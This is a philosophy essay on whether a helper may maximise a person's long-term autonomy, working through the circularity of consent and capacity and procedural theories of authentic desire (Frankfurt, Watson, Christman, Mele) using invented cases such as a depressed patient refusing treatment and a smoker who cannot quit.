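# Can maximising a person's long-term autonomy be justified? Procedural theories of autonomy and the circle between consent and capacity

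## What is the objective, and why does it seem to need both consent and capacity?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. In medicine, autonomy underlies the patient's right to refuse treatment, and it also matters in law and political theory. Much of the writing on autonomy treats it as something other people must respect, but some writers go further and treat it as something other people should bring about.

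That further proposal appears in political philosophy, psychiatry and AI design. In *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, Colburn (2010) argues that the state ought to promote autonomy. For *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, Sjöstrand, Sandman and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight Swedish psychiatrists, some of whom justified treating patients against their will as a way to restore the patients' autonomy. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective for AI systems that represents a long-term aggregate of human power, which is roughly how many different goals people can attain.

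Under the autonomy objective, a helper (a state, a carer or a machine) should act so that a person directs her own actions as much as possible over the long run. She directs an action when it comes from her own judgement and values. Philosophers disagree about what makes these her own. According to procedural theories, this depends only on how she formed or endorsed them. Substantive theories also require certain values, beliefs or social standing.

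### The objective as a sum

Suppose someone could give each stretch of a life, *t*, a score *A<sub>t</sub>* for the amount of self-directed action in it. The helper should then choose the course of conduct π that gives the largest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}A_t\right]$$

Here *t* = 0 is now and *T* is the end of the person's life, which the helper's conduct may hasten or delay. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later years count relative to earlier ones. At γ = 1, a year of self-direction in old age counts as much as one now.

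Two features of the sum cause most of the trouble. First, it allows a helper to lower *A* today for a larger gain later. Second, it has no term for the person's consent, so her agreement or refusal affects *J* only by changing the scores. Someone who wants consent to matter in its own right has to add it as a separate principle.

Ruth, an invented patient, has been severely depressed for a long time. She used to teach, keep an allotment and enjoy arguing with her sister. Now she leaves her letters unopened and lets other people decide when she eats. Her psychiatrist offers a treatment that would probably restore her ability to run her life. Ruth accurately repeats what the psychiatrist told her, but refuses the treatment. She says it frightens her and that there is nothing she wants to get better for. She has no plan to kill herself, endangers nobody else, and left no instructions before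 she became ill.

Ruth resembles a patient in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of a deep fear of it. That patient had once consented to the therapy and benefited, but Ruth has no such history, so nobody can appeal to earlier consent. It also matters that Ruth has no suicide plan. One psychiatrist interviewed by Sjöstrand and colleagues had respected a patient's refusal of medical treatment for depression, but said he could not have waited if she had planned an attempt later that week. The case for treating Ruth therefore has to rest on the self-direction she would regain.

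If the psychiatrist leaves her alone, *A* stays low while the depression lasts. If he treats her by force, *A* falls further for a while and then probably rises and stays high. A psychiatrist who follows the objective would try persuasion first, since treatment she freely agrees to takes away none of her self-direction. If persuasion failed, he would treat her anyway, provided the expected gain in *A* exceeded the loss.

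That proviso matters because Sjöstrand and colleagues report that there are no conclusive data on whether involuntary treatment works, and that a substantial number of patients in follow-up studies disapproved of what the doctors had done. Their interviewees also worried that coercion destroys the trust that later care depends on. So a careful maximiser might well leave Ruth alone. But her refusal would then matter only as evidence of how badly coercion would go, and we don't usually treat refusals that way.

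### Three things the score could measure

Maddox (2025), in *Twenty-two types of autonomy*, urges bioethicists to watch which sense of "autonomy" an argument uses, because the reason for respecting autonomy changes with the sense. Three senses matter for the score *A<sub>t</sub>*. They are close to the three that *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry*, a review of ethical arguments, distinguishes: having decision capacity, being able to make choices, and realising one's own priorities and values.

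The crudest score counts acts of choosing, so a life scores higher the more the person decides. Shopping would then add a lot to a person's autonomy, while a monk who thinks hard for years, takes a vow of obedience and keeps it would score badly from then on, even though the vow may be the most considered thing he ever did. Counting a person's options instead of his choices is not much better. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that autonomy requires an optimal range of options, not merely an adequate one, but he offers no formula for either. He also argues that some people may need access to immoral options before their range is even adequate, which a simple count would probably not capture.

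A different score measures the conditions for choosing. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, summarise the best-known list of these conditions, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The thesis *Capabilities, autonomy, and education* holds that governments have a duty to secure a "meta-capability" of autonomy for individuals (a capability being a real opportunity to do or be something) by providing conditions conducive to it. A helper can provide many such conditions without doing anything to the person herself, for example through schools or honest information. Mental abilities are different because they are part of the person. Ruth lacks them, and forced treatment would supply them but reduce her independence. Anyone who scores conditions therefore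 has to decide how much independence a given gain in ability is worth, and Raz's list gives no way to compare the two.

On the remaining reading, *A<sub>t</sub>* measures how far the person's own values govern her life. This is autonomy as Colburn understands it, in which an agent decides for herself what a valuable life is and lives by that decision. He finds the same idea in Raz and others. His analysis explains why the objective looks neutral about how to live. The claim that the only valuable thing in life is to play Bach's Cello Suites flawlessly fully specifies what to promote. Autonomy in Colburn's sense leaves a blank, which each person fills with her own judgement of what is valuable, and he therefore calls it a second-order value. A state that promotes it need not favour the cellist's values over anyone else's.

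This reading is the closest to the definition of self-directed action and probably gives the objective most of its appeal. For Ruth, though, the blank is hard to fill. If her values are the ones she had as a teacher and a sister, treatment would let her live by them again. If they are the ones she has now, she cares about very little except avoiding the treatment, and force would override that. Under the formula, the aim is to raise *A* in both cases, and we can't use it to tell which case is hers. Colburn also admits that a second-order value can be oppressive. His example, the view that it is valuable to follow your parents' values, has a blank in it too.

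### Freedom, well-being and the whole life

More autonomy does not simply mean more freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, with enough resources to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. Nobody locks Ruth's door and she has money in the bank, so removing external obstacles would do little for her. The two ideas are closer on "positive" conceptions of freedom, which include the skills and means for reaching an end. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, only an extremely skilled archer is free in this sense to win at Olympic archery. Even so, a person could have many such skills and use them all in a life that somebody else picked for her.

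John Stuart Mill counted individuality, which later writers read as autonomy, among the elements of well-being, while others hold that autonomy is a reliable means to well-being. Neither view makes autonomy and well-being identical. People use their autonomy to harm themselves, and some people are content even though others manage their affairs.

The distinction bears on whether treating Ruth would be paternalism, that is, interference with her choice for her own good. If autonomy is part of her good, forcing treatment on her for the sake of her autonomy is a familiar kind of paternalism. The Ethics Blog (2013) describes a tendency in bioethics to stop overriding people's choices "for their sake" and to do it "for the sake of future autonomy" instead. This changes little for the patient, but it changes the justification somewhat. A doctor who would not presume to know what is good for Ruth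 might still claim to know what would put her in a position to decide. That claim is more modest, which explains much of the justification's appeal.

An autonomous life also differs from an autonomous choice. An addicted smoker may be autonomous in general and yet, on some accounts, lack autonomy over smoking. *J* is a sum over the whole life, while consent and capacity apply to a single choice. Clinicians now assess capacity for a specific decision at a specific time.

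Medical ethicists disagree about whether to respect autonomous choices or autonomous persons. In *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, Walker (2014) criticises the field's most influential textbook, Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, for focusing on autonomous choices and actions. She thinks respect belongs to the autonomous person. Respecting a person is not obviously the same as increasing her total autonomy over a lifetime, so Walker's position may support the objective less than it seems to.

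The two levels can conflict, since Ruth's refusal might be an autonomous choice that leads to a less autonomous life. Some philosophers argue against voluntary euthanasia and suicide on the ground that autonomy can never support a choice that reduces autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such arguments may prove too much. If they were right, autonomy would give us no reason to respect any decision that narrows later choice, including the monk's vow.

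Without a further check, the objective would justify a lot of interference, and not only with people who are ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have and that protects them from unchecked paternalism, from ideal autonomy, which very few people may reach. The sum has no term for the minimal status, so a helper who maximised the sum would find something to improve in almost everyone, such as a weak will or too much deference to an older brother. Consent is the obvious check, but the helper then needs to know whose consent to wait for, which raises the question of capacity.

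### The circle

The requirement of consent and the requirement of capacity now have to support each other, and two common statements about them make a circle:

1. Consent is valid only if the person has decision capacity, has the relevant information and is free from coercion.
2. Decision capacity is the ability to give valid consent.

Valid consent here means consent that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person. Capacity is a standard requirement for valid consent. The University of Hertfordshire's *Consent and people with an intellectual disability* (2021), for example, states that consent must be voluntary, informed and made with capacity.

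The second line is less often stated so bluntly, and not everyone would accept it. The philosopher Hawkins comes close when she introduces decision-making capacity as what separates people who can meaningfully exercise authority over their treatment from those who cannot, just after observing that not everyone is in a position to give informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity describes it more loosely as the ability to make one's own medical decisions, chiefly decisions to consent or refuse. In practice, clinicians test for abilities such as understanding and reasoning, which may offer a way out of the circle. But if we substitute the second line into the first as it stands, we get that consent is valid only if the person is able to give valid consent, which is true but of no use to Ruth's psychiatrist.

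So far, the circle is one of definition, because a reader who understood neither term could not learn either from the other. An independent account of either term would remove the circle.

The justification could still be circular after the cure. Doctors cite a patient's capacity to justify honouring her decision, and her incapacity to justify overruling it. The abilities behind capacity come in degrees, but the verdict has to be yes or no, because somebody must have decisional authority, the standing to settle what is done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, setting the threshold means balancing freedom of choice against the protection of vulnerable people. Deciding how much understanding is enough therefore partly involves deciding which decisions others ought to honour. So the verdict on Ruth rests partly on the kind of judgement it is meant to justify.

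The remaining form is a circle over time, which no definition will remove because it concerns the order of events. The treatment would give Ruth capacity, but if only her valid consent can authorise it, she needs that capacity before she is treated. The natural reply is that she will approve once she is well. One psychiatrist in the Swedish interviews said of a psychotic patient who rejects medicine that "when he is better, he will want it", and another spoke of presumed consent. They may be right about what patients will later want, but the treatment itself helps to produce that approval, and it is not clear how the approval can then authorise the treatment in advance.

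Ruth's refusal creates a problem for the objective whether or not she has capacity. If she has capacity, her refusal settles the matter, and a psychiatrist who honours it gives up the gain in long-term autonomy that he was meant to pursue. If she lacks capacity, her refusal does not settle it, but on a single standard of capacity her consent would not have settled it either. (Some theorists set a lower bar for accepting a beneficial treatment than for refusing it.) Somebody else must then decide for her, on some ground other than her consent. Maximising her long-term autonomy is one possible ground, but that objective seemed to need her consent in the first place.

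Severe depression does not necessarily mean that a person lacks capacity. In published studies, depressed patients often did about as well as matched controls on the standard test of capacity. Critics reply that someone who no longer cares what happens to her may weigh risks differently, even if she understands them well. Ruth could pass the test, and a psychiatrist who still wanted to treat her would then have to explain what it had missed without simply pointing to her refusal.

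## What makes a choice a person's own, on procedural theories?

Ruth understands her refusal well enough, but it may not come from motives that are really hers, and a capacity test could miss this. A psychiatrist who wants to argue that the motives aren't hers needs an account of when a motive belongs to a person. Procedural theories offer several, none of which depends on what the motive is for.

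The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy sorts the usual requirements into competence conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which cover whether the person's desires and values are her own. The best-known theories are mostly about authenticity, and a simpler case than Ruth's shows how these theories differ.

Len, another invented example, is a bus driver who has smoked since he was fifteen and has tried to stop eleven times. Before each break he resolves not to smoke, then lights a cigarette. Nobody makes him do it, and in a plain sense he wants the cigarette. Yet most people would hesitate to say he is directing himself when he smokes it.

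### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Most of the debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, and later philosophers adapted his account into a theory of autonomy. It relies on people's ability to take a view of their own desires. Frankfurt (2005) later described this as a division of consciousness, which lets us observe what we feel and approve or disapprove of it. Applied to Len, the account runs as follows:

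1. Len has *first-order desires*, which are desires to do or not to do something. He wants to smoke, and he also wants to refrain.
2. His *will*, in Frankfurt's technical sense, is the first-order desire that actually moves him to act. On his break, it is the desire to smoke.
3. He has a *second-order volition*: he wants one particular first-order desire to be his will. He wants the desire to refrain to win.
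4. By forming that volition he identifies with one desire and withdraws from the other. He acts of his own free will when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

Len fails at the last step. Wanting to have a desire would not be enough for step 3. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

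Frankfurt describes three addicts. The unwilling addict is like Len, and it makes sense for him to say that the craving moves him against his will. The "wanton" addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he has no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. Frankfurt holds that this addict's will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whatever he wanted, but that he still takes the drug freely. Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that the willing addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. Anyone who scores self-directed action therefore has to decide whether a contented smoker directs himself, which he does if endorsement is enough but not if control is required.

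Frankfurt puts almost no limits on how a person arrives at a second-order volition. She may form it capriciously, or somebody else may have brought it about. If one man deliberately turned another into a willing addict, Frankfurt thinks both could be fully responsible for the drug-taking.

### The regress

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why second-order volitions should have any special standing. They are desires too, so adding one to Len's conflict only adds another competing desire. Len might also want to be the sort of man who doesn't fuss about his health, and he might not care which of these second-order desires prevails. In general, suppose a desire *d*<sub>1</sub> is mine only if a desire *d*<sub>2</sub> endorses it and *d*<sub>2</sub> is also mine. Then *d*<sub>2</sub> needs a *d*<sub>3</sub>, and so on. If we stop at some level, the top desire makes the desires below it mine,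 though nothing has made it mine.

Frankfurt had seen the problem in 1971. He answered that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no question about them remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it seemed to mean only that the person refuses to go any further up the orders. He added that if commitment makes a desire a person's own, the hierarchy of desires doesn't explain why, because people mostly commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires.

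Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, where he compares identification to checking a sum (Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Someone who has added up a column of figures can stop checking without being arbitrary if he finds no discrepancy and expects none. A person can likewise stop evaluating his desires once no conflict or doubt is left. If Len decides for abstinence in this wholehearted way, the conflict between two parts of Len becomes a conflict between Len and his craving, and when he smokes, the craving moves him to act against his will.

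The comparison answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it doesn't show that the result is Len's own. Repeated checks of a sum are useful because they would probably reveal a mistake. If every check used the same faulty calculator, getting the same answer each time would prove nothing. Likewise, a lack of doubt is evidence of ownership only if the person would have had doubts when there was reason for them.

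Peeters has a different objection, that a desire I disown is still mine. He draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who thought that Freud's patient the "Rat Man" fell ill less from mixed feelings about his father than from trying to disown one of them. This is a good reason not to recommend wholeheartedness as a way to live, but it is less clearly an objection to Frankfurt's claim about which desires a person stands behind. Frankfurt replied that disowning a desire doesn't require hiding it from oneself.

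In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt located wholeheartedness in *satisfaction*, a state in which the person has no tendency to change how things stand with her. This stops the regress, because satisfaction is not an act or an attitude and so needs no further endorsement. But Peeters reports Velleman's objection that somebody may lack any inclination to change because she is depressed. Ruth sees nothing to get better for and has no urge to see things differently, so she may count as satisfied with her refusal, although quite possibly her illness has removed the urge. Frankfurt did say that the satisfied person must have some reflective awareness of her condition, but Ruth may have that too. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that the analysis fails because it rests on the person's own attitudes to her desires; in Ruth's case, the psychiatrist doubts those very attitudes.

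Watson's own solution appeals to a person's values instead of the hierarchy. He suggests that these are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her actions come from her values, but Len's smoking does not come from his. The regress stops because nobody can step back from all her values at once, since she has to rely on some of them to reject others.

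This shows that everybody must have some standpoint, but not that the standpoint is her own. A recruit who has absorbed the values of a sect cannot reject them all at once either. Watson partly anticipates the worry when he notes that a person's upbringing may leave her with an aversion to divorce even after she stops seeing any reason for it. He doesn't count that aversion among her values. But this doesn't exclude the recruit's values, because the recruit sincerely judges that the sect is right. Watson also warns that a strong desire or a drug can influence a person's judgements for a while, which he admits makes it harder to say what her values are. A depression that lasts for years makes it harder still, because there may be no recent cool moment that shows what she values.

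### Why theorists added history

Suppose that a hypnotist works on Len in his sleep. Len wakes up wanting to be moved by his craving, with no doubts and with values to match. He now has everything that Frankfurt and Watson ask for. Frankfurt, who thought that the origin of a volition did not matter, could accept that Len now smokes freely. Many others could not, and they added conditions about the past. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to the regress along these lines, the "structural" one of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman and the "procedural" one of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. (That is a narrower use of "procedural" than the usual one, which covers both groups.)

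Dworkin's early theory kept identification and added *procedural independence*. A person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires and values, and if nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to him. Len as first described fails the identification condition, while hypnotised Len meets it but fails the independence condition, which seems right. But a nurse who shows Len a scan of his lungs also influences what he identifies with. Dworkin saw that he had to distinguish influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them, which requires some idea of how those faculties work when working well.

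In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin dropped the identification requirement and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also treated autonomy as a feature of persons more than of single acts, so the original Len can count as an autonomous man who has a problem with cigarettes.

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, replaces identification with a weaker attitude and ties it to history. A person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if she would feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on it with knowledge of how she came to have it. Being alienated means feeling the trait as a constraint, wanting to be rid of it and resisting its effects, not merely lacking enthusiasm for it. Christman adds that she must be able to alter the traits that alienate her, and that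 nothing, such as drugs or intimidation, may distort her reflection so as to guarantee its outcome.

His example is a woman who is devoted to revolutionary politics only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, it is not autonomous. But disliking the history of a trait is not enough to make the trait non-autonomous. A man may think his parents were too strict and still accept the person he became.

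The original Len fails Christman's test on two counts, because he wants to be rid of his craving and cannot get rid of it. The result for hypnotised Len depends on how thorough the hypnotist was. If Len would be appalled to learn what had happened, he fails, as he should. But a thorough hypnotist would also have made him grateful for the treatment, so he would hear the whole story without feeling alienated. Christman can fairly reply that the hypnotist has distorted Len's reflection too, but then Len fails only because of the ban on distortion, not because of how he feels about his craving.

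Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, makes a similar point and adds a dilemma about the imagined reflection. If we imagine Len reflecting with his present psychology, he uses standards that the hypnotist gave him. If we instead give him general standards of what people reasonably want, the verdict no longer depends on Len, though Christman meant it to. For a single night's hypnosis, we could avoid this dilemma by using the standards Len had the day before, but this doesn't work when the influence began in childhood, because he has no earlier standards to use.

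Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) relies less on how the person would feel. Mele starts with somebody who has full self-control and gives three further conditions that are together sufficient for autonomy: nothing has compelled or coerced her into having her motives, her beliefs allow her to deliberate in an informed way, and she deliberates reliably. The ban on compulsion is about history. In Mele's sense, a person is compelled to have a value if

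- it reached her by bypassing her capacities to control her own mental life,
- she cannot in practice shed it,
- she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and
- none of her other values, past or present, would support her identifying with it, leaving aside any that she acquired through similar bypassing and cannot shed.

In Mele's example, a dean wants Beth, an easygoing philosopher, to be as productive as her colleague Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's values. The two women now have matching psychologies. If autonomy depends only on the present structure of a person's psychology, they must be equally autonomous. Mele thinks they differ in autonomy because Ann developed her values under her own control.

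This deals better with the careful hypnotist. Len's gratitude cannot make his new love of smoking his own, because the hypnotist produced both. The original Len fails for a simpler reason, his lack of self-control over cigarettes. Mele's last clause also implies that if the hypnotist had strengthened Len's desire to quit, Len would not have been compelled to have that desire, even though he never asked for the hypnosis, because his existing values would have supported it. A theory about whose motive it is does not settle whether the hypnotist was entitled to strengthen it.

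Historical tests therefore handle sudden manipulation reasonably well, Mele's better than Christman's, but they have more trouble with slow influences. Years of cigarette advertising may have shaped Len by giving him things to think about, without bypassing any of his capacities. Mele would then have to look for a fault in Len's beliefs or deliberation. Rodríguez Apólito (2020), in *Limiting Heteronomy*, judges existing procedural theories adequate for isolated cases of manipulation but ill-suited to oppression that affects a person's whole development.

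### Starting from attitudes nobody chose

Upbringing raises a difficulty even when nobody is oppressed. Len did not choose the values by which he condemns his smoking. He got most from his parents and a few from the other drivers. Suppose a value is his own only if he adopted it by reflecting with values that were already his own. His first values could not meet this condition, so neither they nor anything he built on them would be his own. The same would be true of everybody.

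The sensible response is to reject the supposition, and all the main theorists can do so. Frankfurt allows that something other than the person may be responsible for her having a free will. Christman requires only that Len would not now disown the values he grew up with. Mele rules out a past in which someone bypassed Len's capacities, but he does not require Len to have chosen his first values, and a small child has few capacities to bypass.

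It also helps to think of autonomy as developing gradually. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes how parents treat a child as partly responsible while she is still becoming so: "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." He was writing about responsibility, but ownership of one's values could plausibly develop in the same way, as a child learns to question what she was taught and to drop some of it. Values she did not choose can then become hers, again because she is increasingly able to examine them. This leaves open whether values that came from a medical treatment could become a patient's own in time. Even if they could, that alone would not show that the treatment was permissible.

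### Autonomous until someone shows otherwise

Quante thinks it is a mistake to search for a complete list of conditions. He observes that Frankfurt and Christman agree about the extremes. A person who wholeheartedly endorses a trait is autonomous with respect to it, and one who is deeply alienated from it is not. Most people's attitudes fall between these extremes, in mild approval, mild disapproval, indifference or indecision. Quante thinks a person can reach any of these attitudes autonomously. Disapproving of one's own smoking is as much an exercise of autonomy as approving of it, since both require the capacity for critical self-evaluation. Deep alienation is incompatible with autonomy only because it impairs a person's ability to function. So if Len lacks autonomy when he smokes, it is because he cannot stop, and Quante thinks even this explanation needs examining.

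He proposes a default-and-challenge structure, in which we treat people as autonomous unless somebody raises a specific doubt and supports it with adequate reasons. Philosophers and scientists can investigate which circumstances defeat this presumption, but they should not expect to produce a complete list. *Disputing Autonomy* supports a related approach, on which autonomy is something people claim, dispute and settle among themselves rather than a metaphysical fact about the structure of the mind.

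Under this arrangement the regress is only a minor problem, because nobody has to support a second-order desire with a third-order one until there is reason to doubt it. The same is true in Frankfurt's example of checking a sum, but here other people may raise the doubt, so the discussion doesn't end just because Ruth has no doubts herself. The starting-point problem is also less serious, because an unchosen upbringing is normal and doesn't in itself count as a challenge.

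This seems the best of the available ways to stop the regress, largely because it promises less than the others. It settles who has to make the case, but not which cases succeed. "He was hypnotised" is a good challenge to Len's autonomy, and "he is only a bus driver" is a bad one. The difference is presumably that hypnosis can damage a person's ability to evaluate his own motives and driving a bus can't. In the same way, if Ruth's psychiatrist points to her depression, he has to show what it has done to her ability to evaluate. (The law's presumption that adults have capacity works in much the same way, and leaves the same work to be done.)

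### What competence has to supply

On each of these theories, a person's reflection makes a motive her own only if the reflection is good enough. Suppose Len has a high fever and, while thoroughly confused, forms the volition to smoke for the rest of his life. Hardly anyone would say that this settles what he really wants. To explain why not, a theorist needs an account of competence that doesn't define it as the ability to make autonomous choices, since that would make the explanation circular.

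Frankfurt says that forming second-order volitions takes rational capacities, but he doesn't say how well they must work. Watson requires a cool moment free of self-deception, without elaborating. Dworkin names some influences that subvert reflection but gives no full account of what they damage.

Christman goes further with a list of competences that includes rationality, self-control, freedom from psychosis and similar conditions, minimally accurate information, and the ability to act on one's motives. He does not mention autonomous choice in describing any of these. In a 2009 version, which Quante quotes, Christman adds bodily, social and emotional abilities, but calls this account of competence "clearly incomplete".

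Mele gives the most detail about what autonomy requires. He takes self-control to be roughly the ability to act on one's better judgement when a desire pulls the other way, and we can find out whether Len has it by watching what he does on his breaks. Informed beliefs and reliable deliberation can also be explained without reference to autonomy. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, such as Bernard Berofsky, go further and treat autonomy as only a set of competences, chiefly the ability to respond to reasons. On that view no desire needs a higher one to endorse it, so Watson's regress doesn't arise, but Berofsky still has to explain what it means to respond to reasons well. Quante relies on the capacities that people normally have and leaves the list of possible defects open.

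We can therefore describe competence without going in a circle, at least in outline, but it is still hard to say what level of ability to require and which abilities to include. "Minimally accurate" information and "normal" self-awareness are matters of degree, and if we set the level by asking whose choices look autonomous, the account becomes circular again. On the question of which abilities to include, Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who tells himself that his love for his cousin Sue is only a friend's concern, although he breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving. A purely intellectual standard of competence would miss Jude's problem, because he reasons properly and still misleads himself about what he feels. Len's resolve to quit might be a little like this if it were only his mother's voice telling him that smoking is a filthy habit.

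Ruth's psychiatrist might argue that her refusal is not really hers and that she therefore lacks capacity. On a theory like Christman's, though, her refusal is not hers if she would disown the fear behind it on competent reflection, so he has to know what competent reflection would involve for her before he can argue this. If he defines it as reflection that would lead her to accept treatment, he is again using her refusal as evidence that she lacks capacity. He could make a better case with evidence about her abilities that doesn't depend on what she decides, such as whether she can still imagine her old life on the allotment clearly enough to compare it with the one she has now.

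## Can a choice pass every procedural test and still not be autonomous?

Len wants to stop smoking, and a procedural theorist can use that wish to explain why Len doesn't direct himself. The hardest cases for procedural theories are people who don't want to change because their whole outlook fits the life that seems to be the problem.

The best-known example is the deferential wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband likes and moves to whatever city suits his career. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

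Many people feel that the deferential wife lacks autonomy, but they can easily feel this for the wrong reason, by assuming that she has no better option. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, observes that most women who accept unequal relationships do so because their other options are worse. Such a woman has an external problem, like someone who hands her purse to a mugger. To isolate a purely internal problem, Garnett stipulates that nobody threatens the wife, that divorce would not ruin her, and that she would defer even if she had better options.

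She then does well on every test from the previous section. She wants her husband's wishes to move her and has no doubts about it, which satisfies Frankfurt's test. Asked in a cool moment to describe a good life, she would describe this one, which satisfies Watson's. If she learned how her upbringing had produced her ideal of marriage, she might well be grateful to her parents, so she passes Christman's historical test. And no one need have bypassed her capacities, as Mele's brainwashers did, since she could have learned deference the way other children learn honesty. Garnett thinks no refinement of these tests will change the result, because theorists who don't believe in a metaphysical "true self" have to define the self in terms of a person's actual psychology, and people vary so much that almost any attitude could be central to someone's self. He calls this the problem of the plastic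 self.

The willing slave, who competently decides to become another man's slave and never regrets it, raises a different difficulty. Nothing is wrong with how he formed and endorsed his preference, and Gerald Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person could be a slave. Critics say the willing slave lacks the power to run his own life. Unlike the wife in Garnett's example, he could not leave if he changed his mind. He resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy with a craving that would move him even if he weren't.

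People form *adaptive preferences* by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's example is a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he didn't want them. Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, so a historical theorist has some grounds for denying that the resulting preference is autonomous. Cases of oppression are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti doesn't endorse the abuse, though she may endorse staying. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman in her position could reflect critically, reject the alternatives and stay autonomously.

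Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who has good grades and many friends but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her appearance, and on reflection she might accept the standard she is trying to meet. Critics object that she would not have wanted all this without the oppressive norms that tie a woman's worth to her looks. That can't be the whole objection, since Len might not want to quit smoking if he had never seen a health campaign. The critics also have to say that the norms are bad, which means judging the content of what she values.

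Some people accept a restrictive life without having adapted in this way. Uma Narayan describes a community of Sufi women in India who live in seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that this limits their education and mobility, but they value the standing it gives them. Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion. Sarah Buss has a similar view and lists depression among the afflictions that can undermine self-government. On a view like hers, the deferential wife directs her own life, but Ruth may not if her depression is severe enough to distort her reasoning.

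### What the critics would add

On the *strong substantive* accounts of Natalie Stoljar and others, the wife isn't autonomous because she acts on false norms about the role of women. Garnett objects that having false values is bad but isn't obviously a failure to govern oneself. Sonya Charles narrows the condition to false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. Garnett answers that a belief that will reduce someone's self-direction later does not thereby reduce it now. His answer is fair as a point about what autonomy is, but a helper who follows the autonomy objective must still count the later loss, because *J* adds up the later years too.

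Marina Oshana defines autonomy by a person's social position as well as her mind. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) contrasts this with Christman's view, on which a lack of education damages autonomy only if it damages a person's capacity to reflect, or if she would feel alienated if she reflected on it. For Oshana, a person must be able to manage the key aspects of her life even when others try to control her, and she must have an adequate range of options, whether or not she minds having few. The willing slave does not meet the first condition, however well he reflects. The wife has the power to run her life but declines to use it, and Oshana holds that someone who gives up his choices is not fully autonomous even if he could still make them. The monk is not fully autonomous for the same reason.

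*Weak substantive* accounts do not directly limit what a person may choose, but they require her to have certain attitudes towards herself. Benson's later work requires that she have a sense of her own worth. This requirement may not settle the wife's case. She ranks her wishes below her husband's, which suggests that she lacks self-worth, but she is also proud of her role and might consider herself fit to decide on it.

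Andrea Westlund asks instead whether the wife can answer for her commitments when somebody challenges them. She need not win the argument or enjoy having it, but she must be able to explain in her own terms why she lives as she does, rather than only repeat what her husband thinks. Hill's description leaves open whether she could do this, which may be one reason people disagree about her.

### Tracking what matters

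Another group of critics thinks procedural theorists leave out the ability to see what is worth choosing. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, calls a view "formal" if it puts no substantive constraint either on a person's choices or on the attitudes and capacities behind them. He wants to add *normative capacity*, the ability to recognise and respond to the reasons and values that bear on a choice. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, makes this ability central and authenticity secondary. A person can have the capacity without using it well, as when a woman can see that a job will be bad for her but takes it anyway.

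Knutzen starts from the idea that we leave autonomous people to live with the results of their choices partly because we hold them responsible for those choices. If a motive is truly mine, I am responsible in the weak sense that acting on it shows what I am like. But he thinks that being "on the hook" for the consequences also requires being able to tell what makes a choice good or bad. Someone who can't is like a blindfolded person throwing darts. Knutzen imagines a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous, and asks whether we would have more reason to let her if she had a settled outlook of her own or if she were sensitive to the reasons for and against doing it.

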